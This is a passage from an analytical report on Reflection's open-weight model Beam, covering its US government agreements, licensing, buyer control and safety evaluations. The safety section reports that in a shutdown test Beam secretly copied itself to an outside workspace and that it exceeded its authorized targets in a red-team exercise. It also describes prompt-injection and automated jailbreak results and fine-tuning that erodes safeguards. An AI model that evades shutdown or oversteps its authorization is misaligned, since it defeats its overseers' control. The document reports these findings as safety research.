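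Open weights offer some protection, since a supplier can't take back a model that the Pentagon already holds. TechSpot reads the choice of Nvidia and Reflection as a push toward open models. Nvidia's agreement centers on its own Nemotron models, so the Pentagon doesn't depend on Reflection for an American open model. If Nvidia bought Reflection, which the two discussed in October, Nvidia would own both companies' models.

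### Why Anthropic was missing

The Pentagon had relied on Anthropic's Claude. The military began using it in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025, the department accepted contract terms that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed that policy on January 9, 2026, with a memo requiring AI companies to offer their models for "any lawful use", according to a March letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

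Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon responds that defense software must be available for all lawful purposes. Hegseth argued in court that a model with too many restrictions could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

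The two sides disagree about who should decide on uses that the law permits but the developer considers unsafe. This matters because the law permits a lot. No law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and it regularly buys commercial data that includes Americans' personal information, as Warren (2026) points out in a letter to Hegseth. A Pentagon directive requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it without Congress because it is the department's own policy.

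The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked the government-wide ban. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and found no retaliation, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. It had not decided whether to do so by November 20, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

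The dispute removed a strong competitor, but other companies have benefited more visibly than Reflection. By September 10, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Michael said users of Maven, Palantir's military data system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Vincent doesn't report him mentioning Reflection, which still had no model to offer.

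### Senator Warren's questions

On July 6, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Hegseth ten sets of questions about the May agreements. She asked why the department had chosen Reflection "given that the company has yet to publicly release any AI model", and what criteria it had used. She also asked whether any official had communicated with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives about the award. The letter contains no evidence of such contact, and its footnote to that question cites a Wall Street Journal article on Reflection's Korean data center.

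The department may have chosen Reflection because few American companies were building large open-weight models, and an agreement signed early could cover a model released later. It has not publicly explained its choice.

A second letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), went to Laskin and the heads of six other companies. Warren asked each for the signed agreement and a list of the products it covered. She also asked how much of the military's use of its technology the company's staff could see, and whether the company could stop a use it considered unacceptable. OpenAI, which was not among the recipients, had already published parts of its contract. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" but keeps the models in the cloud, where OpenAI can run its own checks, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Reflection has published nothing comparable.

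Warren set a July 20 deadline for replies to both letters, and neither the department nor Reflection appears to have replied publicly. In an August 4 letter to the Pentagon's inspector general, Warren and other senators complained that they had "repeatedly sought, and failed to obtain" an explanation of awards to companies with ties to the Trump family. That complaint wasn't limited to Reflection, and it doesn't show whether the department answered the questions about the company privately.

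Beam's release has made some of these questions more pressing, because its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict what people use the model for. The Pentagon could download Beam like anyone else and run it without Reflection's knowledge. Only a promise in the unpublished agreement could rule out particular uses.

### The Energy Department memorandum

Reflection announced its agreement with the Energy Department on May 22, 2026. It is a memorandum of understanding, according to Hansen of MeriTalk, who asked both parties for comment and got no response. Reflection is to provide the "foundational intelligence layer" for the department's 17 national laboratories as part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

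Under the memorandum, Reflection would supply models that the department can customize with its own data, and the models would apparently run on the department's computers. Axios wrote that Reflection "will use DOE's compute", which could also mean that the company gets computing time for its own work, but the first reading fits the rest of the article better. As planned, the arrangement is close to the AI factory that Olson described, because the laboratories already have the private data and some of the world's largest supercomputers, and Reflection would add the model.

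The work is meant to support 26 research challenges, including fusion energy, biotechnology and nuclear data analysis. A fusion laboratory, for example, might fine-tune Beam on its simulation code and the logs of past runs, then use it to find out why a new simulation failed. Reflection's public wording is more cautious than "foundational layer" suggests. It wrote that it "is prepared to equip" the laboratories' scientists, which doesn't commit it to a delivery date.

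Hardware could be an obstacle. The Department of Energy wants anything produced for the Genesis Mission to be "architecture-agnostic", according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. This presumably means it should not depend on one maker's chips. Several of the laboratories' largest supercomputers use AMD or Intel processors, but Beam's 4-bit version is in an Nvidia format. A laboratory without suitable Nvidia chips would probably have to use one of the larger versions and do extra engineering.

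A scientist who wants to retrain a model or study its parameters needs its weights. But Laskin went too far when he told Axios that "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model", because OpenAI had already deployed its closed models at the national laboratories and worked with their scientists.

OpenAI also has a memorandum with the department to "explore" further collaboration. By December 2025, 24 organizations had signed such documents, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI. Reflection had no model that a laboratory could try when it joined them.

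### Arcee and Genesis-Science-1

Two months later, the department chose another company, the American open-weight model developer Arcee AI, to build an open model with it. On July 22, 2026, the two announced Genesis-Science-1, a language model with about a trillion parameters for scientific research. Arcee has secured the computing power and is responsible for the training. The department's scientists choose the problems, supply data and judge the results, according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). Arcee planned to release the weights by the end of the year.

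Genesis-Science-1 is meant for messier work than most benchmarks contain. A researcher may inherit old Fortran code, a half-finished set of simulations and conflicting logs, and have to decide what to run next. Arcee plans to train the model in "workbenches" that reproduce such situations, including the tools and the failures. To succeed, the model has to take the work from a plan to a report that another scientist can check, according to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*.

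Reflection is to supply general models that laboratories can adapt, while Arcee is building one specifically for science. Neither company has claimed exclusive rights, and a laboratory could use both companies' models, perhaps Beam to write ordinary software and Genesis-Science-1 to plan experiments.

Reflection and Arcee compete in practice, since both offer an American model that a laboratory can keep and modify. Laskin had called Reflection's technology "the open model base of the Genesis mission". But the program's website lists Arcee as the first industry partner in the Department of Energy's open-weights program, and lists no other. This may be because Arcee already had a 400-billion-parameter model, Trinity Large, in July, while Reflection had nothing to release for another three months.

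Reflection could still join, because on August 7 the Department of Energy (2026) invited other organizations to contribute open-weight models, both for fine-tuning and for immediate use. It asked for models with "transparent provenance", meaning a clear record of where they came from. Reflection has described Beam's training in detail but has not released the data, so Beam's eligibility may depend on how strictly the department applies that condition.

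### What the agreements commit anyone to

| | War Department | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 1, 2026 | May 22, 2026 |
| Type of document | "Agreement", with no further detail published | Memorandum of understanding |
| Money | Not published | Not published |
| Duration | Not published | Not published |
| Exclusivity | None; seven other companies have agreements | No sign of any; at least 24 other organizations signed memoranda |
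| Reflection's part | "Provide resources" to deploy its technology at Levels 6 and 7 | Supply models that the laboratories can customize |
| The department's part | Not published | Apparently computing power; nothing else published |
| Known use of Beam in early December 2026 | None | None |

"Provide resources" could mean engineers, computers or money, and the War Department has not said who pays for them. Warren calls the agreement a contract and an award, which suggests a firmer commitment than a memorandum. But a government contract can set the terms for future orders without requiring the agency to place any. Without the text of the agreements, Reflection's investors can't safely count either one as revenue.

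### Is either department using Beam?

Reflection published Beam's weights on October 16, more than five months after the first agreement and almost five months after the second. The period from then until early December, about seven weeks, is little time to approve new software for a classified network. A national laboratory could have started sooner on an unclassified machine, and its researchers may have downloaded Beam without announcing it. The Genesis Mission's first-year group had 297 projects by October 8, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), but none has publicly reported using Beam.

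There is also no evidence that Reflection's models are in use on GenAI.mil, the military's best-known AI platform. GenAI.mil is a separate service for unclassified work, and more than 1.3 million people had used it by May. It offered Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). An official told Vincent in September that the platform had no API access. That would make it poorly suited to a model like Beam, which Reflection built largely to run agents.

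Classified use could stay hidden for a long time. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that even the Pentagon's AI office was sharing less than before, and that experts urged it to tell the public more.

No other federal agency is publicly known to have signed with Reflection. Fortune's introduction to Forlini's October article mentions deals with "several" agencies, but the article names only these two departments. The Commerce and State departments have backed Reflection's Korean project but have not announced any purchases of their own. Meta has made its Llama models available across the federal government through the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. Reflection has announced no such arrangement, although any agency can download Beam without one.

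## How much control does the buyer get?

An institution that runs Beam on its own servers can keep its data on site, retrain the model and go on using it whatever Reflection does next. The institution still depends on other companies for chips and better models, and it can't find out exactly what Beam was trained on. Closed developers now offer much of the same data protection, so open weights matter most to buyers who fear losing access or want to change the model.

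### Why buyers want control

Laskin's pitch is "controllable AI". When Reflection unveiled Beam, Constantin quoted him arguing that openness is "the only way to own intelligence". An institution that has downloaded Beam keeps the files, whereas a customer of a closed API loses access to the model when the contract ends.

The pitch appeals to companies that worry about their data. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some executives fear trade secrets they send to OpenAI or Anthropic will reach competitors, or that the two developers will build rival products. Both developers say they don't train on business customers' data, but many security experts told Forlini that the developers may have subtler ways to learn how their customers work.

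The complaints grew in June 2026, when Anthropic began keeping all conversations with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. One adviser said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia and Palantir had restricted their use of advanced models over privacy (*Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*).

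In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies using AI give up not only money but also the knowledge they reveal to make it useful. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, gave a similar warning. In June, Aidan Gomez of the AI developer Cohere wrote in an opinion piece for Fortune (2026) that renting AI "means surrendering operational control". Microsoft, Palantir and Cohere all have products to sell to companies with these worries.

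The developer of a closed model can also raise its price or change how it behaves. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that safeguards on the leading closed models often block harmless work. They also mention that some requests to Fable go to Opus, a weaker Anthropic model, instead.

Chinese open models would solve some of these problems, but Capelouto and Gold write that some Western buyers can't use them. TBPN Digest lists obstacles such as legal exposure and compliance rules, which vary from company to company. They don't amount to a general ban, since Bridgewater and Thomson Reuters both built on Chinese models in 2026.

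### Who can switch a model off?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The next day, a well-known figure published a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic couldn't easily apply a nationality rule on a shared service, so it turned both models off worldwide.

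By several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reported that the order gave no details of the security concern. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to search for and fix security weaknesses, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models.

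American customers lost both models for almost three weeks because of a rule about foreigners. In its client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI systems' users.

Kan and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that access to the best models is "at the mercy of" Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. They add that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra "were similarly delayed", but they don't say when, for how long or on whose orders. The Fable order is their only example with solid evidence. Kan and colleagues also think OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop selling API access to their most capable models.

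A similar order could not have switched off every copy of Beam. Reflection could close its hosted version and Hugging Face could remove the files, but copies on other institutions' servers would keep running. If the US government barred foreign nationals from using Beam, however, a New York bank running its own copy would still have to obey. A ministry in Seoul with its own copy would have more freedom to decide for itself.

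US policy favors open models for now. FutureSearch records that in August 2026 the White House finalized a policy exempting open-weight models from security review. A later administration could reverse the exemption, which would probably affect new releases more than models people had already downloaded.

A closed developer can also limit what its customers do, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations asks whether a state is truly sovereign if a private company can limit the state's use of a decisive military technology.

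### Four ways to run a model

A developer can install a closed model in a private cloud, meaning servers set aside for one customer. Terms vary and are rarely public, so the second column of this table describes a typical arrangement:

| | Closed API | Closed model in a private cloud | Beam on rented servers | Beam on owned servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data goes | To the developer | To servers set aside for the buyer | To the server company's machines | Nowhere, if the buyer blocks outside connections |
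| Who can switch the model off | The developer | The developer or the cloud company, as the contract allows | The server company, but the buyer can move the files | Only the buyer |
| Who can inspect the weights | The developer | The developer | The buyer | The buyer |
| Who can change the model | The developer, which may offer limited fine-tuning | The developer, which may offer limited fine-tuning | The buyer | The buyer |
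| Who supplies the next model | The developer | The developer | Reflection or another open developer | Reflection or another open developer |
| Who finds the chips | The developer | The cloud company | The server company | The buyer |
| Who operates the site | The developer or its cloud company | The cloud company | The server company | The buyer |

A buyer that rents servers still keeps some control. If the server company ends the contract, the buyer can copy Beam to another company's machines, though it may have to wait for chips. But while the contract lasts, the server company controls the hardware. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also demand data that an American cloud company holds abroad, which may matter to a foreign government. Customers of the planned Korean data center would also be renting, and the partners haven't settled who will run the machines.

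Data can also leave a server the institution owns. Constantin reports that Beam, when it had web access, learned on its own to query other AI models. If the insurer from the earlier example gave Beam open web access, an agent might paste part of a medical report into another company's chatbot. To prevent this, the insurer would have to block outside connections or allow only a short list of sites.

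### What closed developers offer on data

Anthropic had a safety reason for keeping conversations. In one kind of attack, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each version can look harmless alone, so a safety system has to compare them to detect the pattern. Xinzhiyuan's *OpenAI announces it won't keep a word of your data* (2026) explains that this requires keeping them for a while.

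On August 19, 2026, OpenAI used the complaints about Anthropic to promote "zero data retention". Under this arrangement, OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. The company also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for misuse across several conversations (Syzov, 2026, *OpenAI seeks to outdo Anthropic with new customer privacy protections*).

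OpenAI says the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. The company is also developing a version that stores encrypted content on its own machines, with keys only the customer holds, according to *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

Anthropic responded the next day that customers would still have to keep 30 days of data for its strongest models, but could store it in their own cloud. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that Anthropic would hold none of the data and that the option would arrive in the autumn. Anthropic had discussed alternatives with more than 100 customers. Syzov notes that it already largely followed zero retention for its other models.

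Companies have to apply for OpenAI's offer, which has several exceptions. OpenAI can exclude particular models for particular customers. Some features, such as a searchable store of the customer's documents, keep data because they can't work without it. OpenAI must also report apparent child sexual abuse material.

Zero retention limits what a developer keeps, but the insurer would still have to send its medical report to OpenAI's servers for processing. That might satisfy a client whose contract forbids outsiders to store its files, but not if the contract forbids the insurer to send them at all. The insurer would also have to trust OpenAI or an auditor to confirm the deletion, whereas its staff can check what leaves its own server.

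A private cloud solves more of the data problem. OpenAI's models already run at the US national laboratories, which handle sensitive research. A buyer worried only about data may get about as much protection from such an installation as from Beam on a rented server, and would get a stronger model. But the buyer still couldn't retrain the model freely or keep it after the contract ended.

The closed developers' strongest argument is better performance, since Beam trails even the leading open models. An institution that runs its own model also takes on more work. Rob Gregory, the security chief of the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini, "You're trading control for responsibility". If the server running Beam fails on a Sunday, the institution has to fix it.

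### What the weights can't tell a buyer

Reflection says in its mission statement that open systems are safer because more researchers can inspect them. Anyone can inspect Beam's weights, but they are very hard to interpret because they are 501 billion numbers, with no written rules such as "send large claims to the fraud team". Researchers can record which parts of a network respond to an input and sometimes link those parts to an idea, but nobody can yet read a model of this size the way a programmer reads software.

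Testing the model is more useful than looking at its weights. Suppose a customer complains that Beam sent a claim to the fraud team because of the customer's address. The insurer can load the version that made the decision, change only the address and run the claim again, many times if the answers vary. A company using a closed API can do this only while the developer keeps the old version available. A bank or insurer that must explain decisions years later may value being able to rerun an old version more than being able to look at the weights.

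Tests can't find every fault. Some of the training data could have taught Beam to behave badly when a prompt contains a rare phrase, and the insurer might never type that phrase. Turing Post notes that Reflection hasn't released its full training data, so outsiders can't search it for such examples either.

The missing data also creates a legal risk. Under Apache 2.0, Reflection supplies the model "as is", with no promise that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. If a publisher sued over Beam's training data, an institution using the model couldn't rely on the licence for protection. It would have to negotiate that protection in a paid contract with Reflection.

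### Who supplies the next model?

A downloaded model stays the same while newer ones overtake it. Kan and colleagues imagine an organization in 2028 that must keep its data on its own machines. In their scenario, no developer has released a suitable new open model, so the organization is stuck with one from 2027 while its competitors use better systems.

Reflection is training a successor to Beam, but Beam's licence doesn't oblige the company to release it. Other developers have become less open. VentureBeat reports that Chinese companies have started moving back towards proprietary models.

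But the buyer isn't tied to Reflection. The insurer's private test and cleaned labels would work with any model, so it could switch to Nvidia's Nemotron or Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking, which is also American and under Apache 2.0. It still needs someone to keep releasing good open models, but that is safer than depending on one company. The insurer might also improve Beam a little by itself. Deutscher reports that Reflection planned to publish recipes for self-distillation, a method that uses a model's own output to improve it.

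Kan and colleagues conclude that the only complete solution is to train a model from scratch and run it on one's own chips. Beam's training took roughly 10 to 11 million GPU-hours. At the $11.50 per chip-hour that Google pays SpaceX, that would cost about $120 million, not counting data, staff or failed experiments. South Korea has budgeted about $350 million for its whole national model program. Some governments can afford this, but few companies would find it worthwhile.

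Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised the Korean deal, discourages governments from building everything at home. He argues that most sovereign clouds will cost more and do less than the services they replace, and calls the result "synchronized mediocrity", according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. The argument suits the US government, which wants its allies to buy American technology. But it is probably right about many countries, since Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

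### Chips and export rules

Beam's 4-bit version uses an Nvidia format, and US export rules cover Nvidia's most advanced chips. If Washington tightened those rules, chips already in a foreign data center would keep working, but the owner might not be able to buy more or replace any that failed.

A commentary in Fortune (2025) describes the same problem in Europe. A European lab can keep its own weights in a French data center, but the center runs on American hardware and software. The commentary calls this "a repackaged dependency". A government can stop a cloud service in a day, while a chip shortage would take years to shut down a working data center, so the phrase is too harsh if it means that holding the weights makes no difference. A foreign buyer could gain more time by stocking spare parts. An American bank has little reason to worry about US export rules on chips.

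### What the licences allow

Open-weight models come with different conditions. The terms for Muse Spark Open in this table come from Marshall and those for Kimi K3 from Kan and colleagues:

| | Beam | Muse Spark Open | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reflection | Meta | Moonshot |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License | Moonshot's own terms |
| Selling access to the model | No permission needed | Separate agreement for companies with over $20 million in revenue | Separate agreement for model services making over $20 million a year |
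| Label on products | None | "Built with Muse Spark Open" | Not reported |

The rules on selling access would affect the planned Korean joint venture, which intends to sell AI services to other organizations, but not the insurer, which only uses the model internally. If the venture offered Muse Spark Open or Kimi K3 and grew past the limit, it would need an agreement with Meta or Moonshot, and either company could refuse or demand a share of the income. It wouldn't need anyone's permission to offer Beam.

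Under Apache 2.0, anyone who passes Beam on to others must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. A company that sues someone for patent infringement over the model loses the patent rights the licence gave it. The licence also doesn't let a company use Reflection's trademarks to promote its own product.

Reflection could release later versions under stricter terms, but it couldn't revoke the licence for the version it published in October. Apache 2.0 is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so an institution that follows its conditions can keep using and changing that version. Reflection could remove the download page, but anyone with a copy could still legally share the version. Reflection could also stop providing the hosted service, technical help and fixes, which the licence doesn't require.

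An institution that relies on Beam should keep its own copy of the weights, the recipes and the licence. The 16-bit weights take up about 1,000 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

### Which buyers gain most?

Governments and companies outside the United States gain the most from being able to keep a model, because an American order could cut off their access to closed services without warning. They benefit most where a weaker model is good enough, and Stanford FSI argues that the success of national AI projects may depend on identifying such uses. A tax office can probably sort letters with Beam, but a laboratory that needs the best available model to design a drug would give up much more by using it.

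Companies also have a strong reason to choose open weights if they resell access to a model, or if they want to retrain one for a narrow, frequent task and have engineers to maintain the system. Hospitals, banks and defense agencies with data they can't send out could use either Beam or a closed model in a private cloud. Beam is the better choice if they also need to change the model or keep the exact version for later checks.

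An American company that wants help with ordinary office work gains little. Zero retention may meet its privacy needs, and a closed model will usually do the work better. A small company without technical staff would probably lose more time to maintenance than to a shutdown like Fable's.

Many institutions can use both open and closed models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* recommends saving the most powerful models for the hardest problems and using open models elsewhere. The insurer could use a closed model for public information and Beam for medical files. It could also keep Beam as a backup in case it lost access to the closed model. One server could process the insurer's daily claims in roughly two hours, so the backup wouldn't need many chips. But the insurer would have to arrange access to those chips and test Beam on its own tasks in advance.

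## Who is responsible for safety when the buyer runs the model?

An institution that runs Beam on its own servers takes over most of the safety work that the developer of a closed model does for its customers. Reflection tested Beam's safeguards before and after release, but has not published any test of how well they work after fine-tuning. Under the EU AI Act, Reflection is responsible for the model, and a typical customer is responsible only for the system it builds.

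### The work that moves to the buyer

| Task | Closed API | Beam on the buyer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | The developer, which can compare requests across customers | The buyer, if it keeps logs |
| Filtering requests | The developer runs filters alongside the model | The buyer chooses and runs any filter |
| Limiting what agents may do | Mostly the buyer, with some limits from the developer | The buyer |
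| Installing fixes | The developer updates the model for everyone | Reflection can publish a fix, but the buyer has to install it |
| Reporting incidents | The developer, and the buyer for its own system | The buyer |

Nobody can recall released weights. If someone found an easy way past Beam's safeguards, Reflection could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would keep the flaw, and people who wanted to exploit it would keep using them.

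Reflection's list of released items doesn't include a separate filter, so the buyer has to find one. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes open models that check text against a policy the user writes. The insurer from the earlier example could write a rule against revealing one customer's medical history to another, and have such a model check each of Beam's answers. The insurer would need extra computing power to run the filter, and staff to review what it flags.

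An agent also needs limits outside the model. Reflection and the testing company Andon Labs have put Beam in charge of a vending business in Reflection's New York cafeteria, where it sets prices and orders stock. Andon Labs caps Beam's spending, and a person has to approve bank transfers. The insurer could likewise let Beam recommend payments but have the payment software block any that a claims handler hasn't approved.

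A dishonest customer could also hide an instruction in a claim file, such as "approve this claim", which is called prompt injection. In Reflection's two tests, a hidden instruction succeeded in 3.1% and 3.6% of attempts. The rates fell to 0.3% and zero when Mirror, Reflection's harness, added a warning to ignore instructions in the material the model reads. A buyer with a different harness has to add that warning itself. The tests used only one fixed attack, and a real attacker would try others.

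### How Reflection trained the safeguards

Constantin reported in October that Reflection had trained a second model as part of its safety work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection made this model by training a copy of the pretrained network that became Beam, so that it would refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

Reflection gave a model its written safety policy and a request, then collected several answers with their reasoning. A judge model discarded the bad answers, and another model rewrote the reasoning so it didn't recite the policy. The safety model learned from these examples without seeing the policy. Reflection then used reinforcement learning, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

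Finally, Reflection combined the safety model with the one it had trained for coding and agent work. Beam generated answers, and the two models served as teachers by scoring how likely they would have been to choose each word. Beam's safeguards are therefore in the same 501 billion parameters as its other abilities, so fine-tuning for one purpose can affect both.

### What the tests found

Reflection's main safety test, Iris, has 1,500 human-written conversations across 15 categories of harm. It includes harmless questions on sensitive subjects to check whether a model refuses questions it should answer.

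| Type of request | What Beam should do | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Unclear but acceptable | Answer | 70.8% |
| Unclear but harmful | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of all harmful requests, the highest rate among the open models Reflection compared. It also turned away nearly three in ten ambiguous but acceptable requests. A fraud team might run into this often, since it has to ask how scams work. On 100,000 everyday prompts, Beam refused or redirected only 3.4%. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions scored about the same as the original on harmful requests, so compressing the model does not seem to weaken its safeguards.

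Persistent attackers succeed more often than these averages suggest. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each harmful goal. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most cases involving cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection. It achieved fewer than half of the biological and chemical goals. Two other companies spent 1,500 hours on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and Reflection added failures from earlier rounds to the model's training.

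Some of the results on agents are worrying for a buyer. In one simulated scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job. Without telling anyone, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish. Its written reasoning usually acknowledged that this was not allowed. Reflection reports a rate of 0.3 across three scenarios of this type. Every case came from this one, so Beam must have done it in most of that scenario's runs. It never resisted shutdown or disabled monitoring in the other scenarios that tested for those behaviors. Beam went beyond its authorized targets in four of five runs of a separate Gray Swan exercise, which it could not complete otherwise.

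Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam adds no material danger compared with similar open models. The evidence mostly supports this rating. The testing company Irregular found that Beam could help skilled attackers with narrow tasks but completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. In a trial with 20 people who had no science background, nine of the ten using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero on planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial was too small to rank the two models.

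Despite its low rating relative to other open models, Beam did well on a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. It scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models and almost twice SecureBio's 31% benchmark for human experts. A relative standard also gets looser over time, because each new open model raises the level of risk that developers use to judge the next one.

### What Reflection did not test or publish

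For an institution, the most important gap in the safety results is fine-tuned models. Reflection presents Beam as a base for customization, but its results cover only the versions it released. Irregular also limited its conclusion to the model "in its tested form".

The technical report gives no safety results by language, so a Korean ministry would have to test for itself whether Beam refuses as reliably in Korean as in English. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company tested Inkling's responses to harmful content in 17 languages. Reflection describes its child safety tests without giving scores, and its comparisons include no closed models.

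Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open models other than Beam and found that Claude's safeguards resisted automated attacks much better. One reason was that the open models sometimes revealed forbidden or secret content in their reasoning while giving a harmless final answer. The insurer should therefore restrict who can see Beam's reasoning and the logs that store it.

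### Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards

Further training can make a model less safe even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed this. After training on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled about 32% of harmful test requests, up from about 5%. A small Llama 2 model went from under 1% to about 16%. Both models are old, and the effect on Beam could be larger or smaller.

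One likely reason is that ordinary examples show the model answering every request and never refusing. *Beyond Safe Data*, a more recent study, found in a simplified medical setting that models can easily learn unsafe behavior from safe data. In that setting, adding reflections on safety to the earliest stage of training worked better than filtering or rewriting the data.

Beam's own training shows how easily safeguards shift. When Reflection combined the safety model with the coding model, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 4.4% in relative terms, while the answer rate for harmless ones rose by 9.9%. Reflection was watching for such changes and had chosen the training data carefully, but an insurer training the model on several thousand claims might not notice them.

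The insurer can test the model before and after fine-tuning with the evaluation tools that Deutscher described. In November, Reflection was still preparing to publish Iris itself. Iris has more than 1,000 harmful requests, enough to detect an overall drop of about three percentage points. A single category of harm may have as few as 70 requests, so a drop in that category might have to reach ten points to be distinguishable from chance.

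These tests can catch a general loss of caution but may miss a fault specific to the insurer, such as revealing one customer's claim to another. The insurer would need its own tests for such faults, including attempts by staff to trick the finished system. If the insurer trained an adapter, it could restore the original safeguards by switching the adapter off.

### Are open models safer?

Some evidence supports Reflection's argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. Ubicloud's study relied on reading the models' reasoning, which closed developers often hide. Reflection chose a Chinese open model for one of its safety comparisons partly because that model shows its full reasoning. An editorial in *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* adds that open models help people defend against cyberattacks, and cites an accidental attack on Hugging Face as an example.

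Openness makes it harder to fix the flaws that people find. The developer of a closed model can correct it for every customer at once and block an account that keeps making harmful requests. Someone with a private copy of Beam can keep making such requests without anyone noticing. This matters because Gray Swan's attacker usually succeeded outside biology and chemistry when it had enough attempts. A determined user could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

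Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out that people need computing power and technical skill to use a released model. So few independent researchers can afford to study a model as large as Beam for long, and few casual troublemakers can run it. But a criminal group could rent a suitable server for about $46 an hour, at the price assumed earlier.

The case for releasing Beam is fairly strong because more capable open models were already available. That argument will be weaker for Reflection's next model if it comes close to the best closed systems, as the company hopes. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Beam to cause serious harm, though Reflection would have no reliable way of knowing if anyone had.

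### Who has legal duties in the EU?

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that people build with them. Reflection is the provider of Beam. The Act exempts free, open-source models from some paperwork, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These exemptions do not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

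A customer that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this usually happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and the customer's duties then cover only its changes. For Beam, a third is at least 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the insurer generated 40,000 practice answers of 5,000 tokens each and trained on them, it would use about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/30,000 of that threshold.

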